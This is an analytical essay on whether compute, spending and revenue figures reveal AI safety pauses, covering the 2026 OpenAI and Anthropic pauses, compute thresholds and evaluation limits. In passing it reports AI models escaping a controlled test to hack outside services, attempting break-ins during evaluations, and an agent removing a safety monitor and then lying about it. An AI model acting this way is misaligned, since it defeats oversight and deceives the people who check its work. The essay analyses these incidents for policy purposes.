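Chip purchases are a useful second indicator because they would probably fall in a credit squeeze. But they would continue during a safety pause, after an improvement in methods, or if developers hid their work, and these three situations have very different implications for safety.

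A change in activity can also have more than one cause. Anthropic says it delayed its next model for safety reasons. Világgazdaság points out that slower development could also improve the company's profits, because most of its computing spending doesn't go toward serving paying customers.

### An illustrative Bayesian example

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change our beliefs about its cause:

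probability of a cause after the evidence ∝ probability before × chance of the evidence if that cause is at work

The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that exactly one of the five causes is at work. The first piece of evidence is the fall in training compute, and the second is that chip purchases keep growing at their old rate.

| Cause | Before | Chance of the fall | After the fall | Chance of steady chip purchases | After both |
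|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pause | 10% | 50% | 9.5% | 90% | 16.7% |
| Credit squeeze | 25% | 60% | 28.6% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Chip or power shortage | 25% | 50% | 23.8% | 30% | 13.9% |
| Better algorithms | 20% | 40% | 15.2% | 80% | 23.7% |
| Work moved out of sight | 20% | 60% | 22.9% | 90% | 40.1% |

A safety pause had a prior probability of 0.10 and a 0.50 chance of producing a fall. Multiplying these gives 0.05. The same products for all five causes add up to 0.525, so the probability of a pause given the fall is 0.05 / 0.525, or 9.5%. This is close to the original 10% because all five causes are about equally likely to produce a fall.

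Steady chip purchases are more informative. They nearly rule out a credit squeeze, but they make hidden work, the most worrying of the five explanations, the leading one.

Suppose the developer announces a safety pause. If 80% of developers that paused for safety would say so, and 2% of the others would make the same claim, the probability of a real safety pause rises to 89%. If 10% of the others would make the claim, the probability is 62%. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how far we trust the company, and very little on the compute figure that prompted the investigation.

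### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes. OpenAI also suspected that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had critical hacking abilities. It stopped some of its work, and Anthropic later announced pauses of its own. Much of the paused work was *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks.

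| Announced | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | RL training on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
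| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the large run restarted. Anthropic described its first pause in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press Trust of India and the Associated Press both carried OpenAI's announcement of its September pause but linked it to different incidents.

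The August pause was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI prioritised safety research when it moved work to more secure systems. On 1 September, after the large run had restarted, it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

Even so, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that the August decision may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February. In mid-August it still insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

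### Could the public figures have shown them?

No public compute, spending or deployment series could have revealed these pauses.

Chip sales figures count purchases, so they don't change when an owner stops using chips for two weeks. Satellite images can show a site's capacity but not what its chips are doing. Hourly electricity records for a single site might show a large run stopping, but developers don't publish them.

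Even a perfect record of chip use would have shown very little. Suppose RL took a fifth of OpenAI's computing power and all the chips used for it stood idle for two weeks of a 13-week quarter. OpenAI's use for the quarter would fall by about 3% (0.2 × 2/13). OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so the world total would fall by less than half a per cent, which is many times smaller than the errors in estimates of quarterly chip sales.

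Records of training compute are no better for detecting a short delay. If frontier training compute grows 5× a year, a six-week delay lowers the expected training compute of a new model on any given date by about 17%. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer publish their training compute, so analysts have to estimate it, and a wrong guess about chip utilisation can easily cause a larger error than that.

Spending did not indicate a pause either. The hyperscalers' third-quarter capex was 84% higher than a year earlier. On 25 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, its finance chief published *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), an optimistic account of the company's computing strategy.

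Deployment figures such as revenue would have led a reader to date the slowdown in research to the wrong quarter. OpenAI's run rate grew by about 70% in the third quarter, which included the August pause, and was flat in October and November. The stock market's reaction was even less helpful, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

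Outsiders know about the pauses from the companies' announcements, which are hard to check. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement, and a commenter asks whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The public evidence can't rule this out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

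Some of Anthropic's other actions are harder to explain as public relations. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Moving good researchers off the next model means losing their work on it, so a company that only wanted to look cautious would be less likely to do it. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

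The delay also came while progress was very fast. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year brings two years of progress at the old rate, or about 21 months' worth if six weeks are lost entirely. Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that it has slowed down even though it is moving much faster than it did in 2025.

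### Whether slower progress buys useful time

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026 he saw a stronger case for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that current models are good subjects for research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk and would give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

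This is the best argument for slower progress, but it supports a deliberate slowdown rather than a downturn, because a downturn may cut researchers' funding even as it gives them more time.

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away and 1,000 people work on preventing harm from it, which gives 4,000 person-years of work. A slump delays the capability by a year but cuts the number of researchers to 800. They then do 5 × 800 = 4,000 person-years of work, so the delay has gained nothing. In general, a delay increases the total only if:

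share of researchers who remain > original time / new time

With a delay of only six months, the share has to be above 4 / 4.5, or 89%, so losing 12% of the researchers would more than cancel the gain. The calculation leaves out some benefits of extra time, such as a chance to learn from accidents or pass a law. But it also counts a researcher in 2027 the same as one in 2030, who would have more capable models to study.

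Safety researchers also need access to those models. *The Checklist*, a post by a safety researcher at a frontier developer, describes staying close to the frontier as perhaps his team's top priority, and lists a shortage of compute among the things that would ruin the team's chance to contribute. This view is convenient for someone at a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but it has some merit, because researchers can't test a deception monitor on a model too weak to deceive anyone.

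A general downturn has one advantage over a voluntary pause by a single developer, in that it slows several companies at once without any agreement. When one developer pauses alone, its rivals can catch up, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a shortage of money slows the poorest companies most, and they aren't necessarily the least careful.

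A slump in AI activity would give legislators longer to write rules, but they might lose interest in a technology that seemed to have failed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If so, a slump could delay the political will to deal with AI's dangers as well as the dangers themselves.

### What a shortage of money does to safety work

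Several technology companies cut teams that worked on the social effects of AI during the 2022–2023 downturn. Twitter dismissed most of its ethical AI team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team as part of its 10,000 job cuts, but kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the ethics and society team had shrunk from about 30 members to seven before it was eliminated.

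These cuts show that such teams aren't protected when a company wants to save money. But they are weak evidence about frontier developers, because the teams mostly worked on problems such as bias and product design. Work on controlling very capable models was growing at the time. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

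OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on long-term AI safety, in May 2024, when money was plentiful. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had lost out to new products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. A boom can also leave fewer resources for safety work, because researchers and chips have more profitable uses.

There is even less evidence that a cash shortage leads companies to release products too early. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and the chatbot soon threatened users and declared love for a journalist. The hurry is better explained by Microsoft's attempt to overtake Google, since the company had plenty of cash even though it had announced job cuts weeks earlier. A developer that couldn't pay for its computing would have a stronger reason to rush, and OpenAI's missed revenue target is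 a reason to watch for this.

Independent safety research depends on a small number of rich donors. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a charitable fund that supported AI safety. Open Philanthropy then paused most new commitments in its programmes on long-term risks, including AI, while it decided how to respond. Fraud, not an ordinary downturn, destroyed FTX, but the collapse showed how quickly the loss of one donor can disrupt the whole field.

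Safety funding is also becoming more dependent on the value of AI shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the charity that controls OpenAI holds about a quarter of the company. Neither the founders nor the charity will spend all of their money on safety, but a crash in AI shares would shrink both sources just as developers were cutting their own budgets. Government institutes that test models are less exposed because they rely on taxes.

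### Unused chips and a later jump

If developers stop training large models but keep buying chips, they can train a much larger model as soon as they restart. Critics of pauses call the unused capacity a *compute overhang* and argue that a sudden jump is more dangerous than steady progress.

Suppose a developer trains one large model a year, each with five times the compute of the last, so that three models in a row use 1, 5 and 25 units. If the developer pauses and skips the second model while its stock of chips keeps growing as before, the third still uses 25 units, because idle chip hours can't be saved for later. But researchers never get to study the 5-unit model, so any dangerous ability that would have appeared there in a mild form might first appear in a stronger one.

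The jump could be bigger if the developer used the pause to find better methods with small experiments, or saved money to buy extra chips later. It could be smaller if the developer expected a long pause and ordered fewer chips, or if a rule required it to grow in steps after restarting.

The effect is small for the pauses of 2026. When training compute grows 5× a year, it rises by about 20% in six weeks, which is a small part of the difference between two generations of models.

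A credit squeeze creates a smaller overhang, because companies never buy many of the chips they would otherwise have used. It can still lead to a jump when investors return, because each dollar would buy more computing power by then and the richest developers could buy or rent equipment from bankrupt ones.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A California law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP.

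Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can calculate a model's training compute, but not its test results, before training begins. Compute is also fairly easy to measure and hard to reduce without losing capability, and a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need a closer look, and then use evaluations to decide what protection a model needs.

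Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the developer Cohere, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples compares Falcon 180B, from 2023, with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that outperformed it a year later. With their published sizes and token counts, the usual formula gives:

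Falcon 180B: 6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

The better model used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model after training or let it use more compute when it answers. She suggests thresholds that change over time and measures that combine compute with other signs of risk.

Hooker's objections have become stronger since then. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, matching it three years later takes only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The largest known training run used 50 times the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses newer models that are as capable as the ones it was meant to catch, and it can't distinguish an average large model from the most powerful one in the world.

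Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that more capable models come from bigger pretraining runs, at a time when developers are turning to reasoning during use. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that, on several tests, each further percentage point requires multiplying the compute used for reasoning by a roughly constant factor. A user with enough money can therefore get much more from a model than its training compute suggests, but each further gain becomes more expensive.

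Two replacements were under discussion by November 2026. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, and would block the training or release of models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. He hasn't proposed specific thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would base limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

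Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a FLOP count does not measure. But thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training and reasoning made the models far more useful. Developers also use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores usually aren't comparable.

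Compute can still be useful to regulators because inspectors can count chips, whereas a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that would restrict the scale of training, with verification because the parties wouldn't trust each other. A limit on compute can slow developers down even if compute is only a rough guide to the danger of any one model. But the total number of chips in the world, or the amount companies spend on them, is a much worse guide than the compute used in a single training run, because regulators can't tell from it which models developers trained.

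### Measures that bear directly on safety

**Evaluation results** show what a model can do and how it behaves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of completing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

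A model that passes every test can still have a failure rate above zero. If it passes *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 100 such tests, the rate could still be 3%, or 300 failures in 10,000 real tasks. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to warn that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

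Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing tests and today's methods for auditing alignment to become less effective. Scores also depend on the budget for each attempt. METR (2026) explains that a fixed budget gives an incomplete picture when results keep improving with more spending. A tester with little money could therefore judge a model harmless even though an attacker with much more could use it to do harm.

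Incident reports describe actual failures, but only those someone has noticed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. A count of reported incidents would not have included this during those months. Counts can also rise because companies look harder. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and a less careful company might have reported none.

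Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. An OECD incident monitor lists *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) as an incident or hazard, so a decision to be more careful adds to a list that readers may treat as a count of failures.

**Time and staff for testing** are closer to what people hope a slowdown will provide. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it published the system card on 3 September, so it had 27 days to gather further evidence and strengthen the safeguards. That is a minimum, because some testing had come earlier. Staff numbers are useful mainly as a share of the total, and companies can inflate them by renaming teams. Neither measure shows whether the testers can stop a release. The monitors' 20% share of compute is more informative than a headcount in one respect, because the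 compute available for monitoring grows with the amount of work that needs checking.

Outside audits could provide evidence missing from public data series. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks. An evaluator could check Anthropic's records to see whether the company really delayed pretraining until January.

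In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that evaluators are getting less complete access than the companies first promised, partly because the companies want to protect their technical secrets. He also thinks developers could game the written risk assessments that Amodei wants the law to require. METR went into Anthropic at the company's invitation, and outsiders can read only a redacted version of METR's report. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access may hesitate to publish bad news, so it matters who pays the auditors, who can remove them, and whether anyone has to act on what they find.
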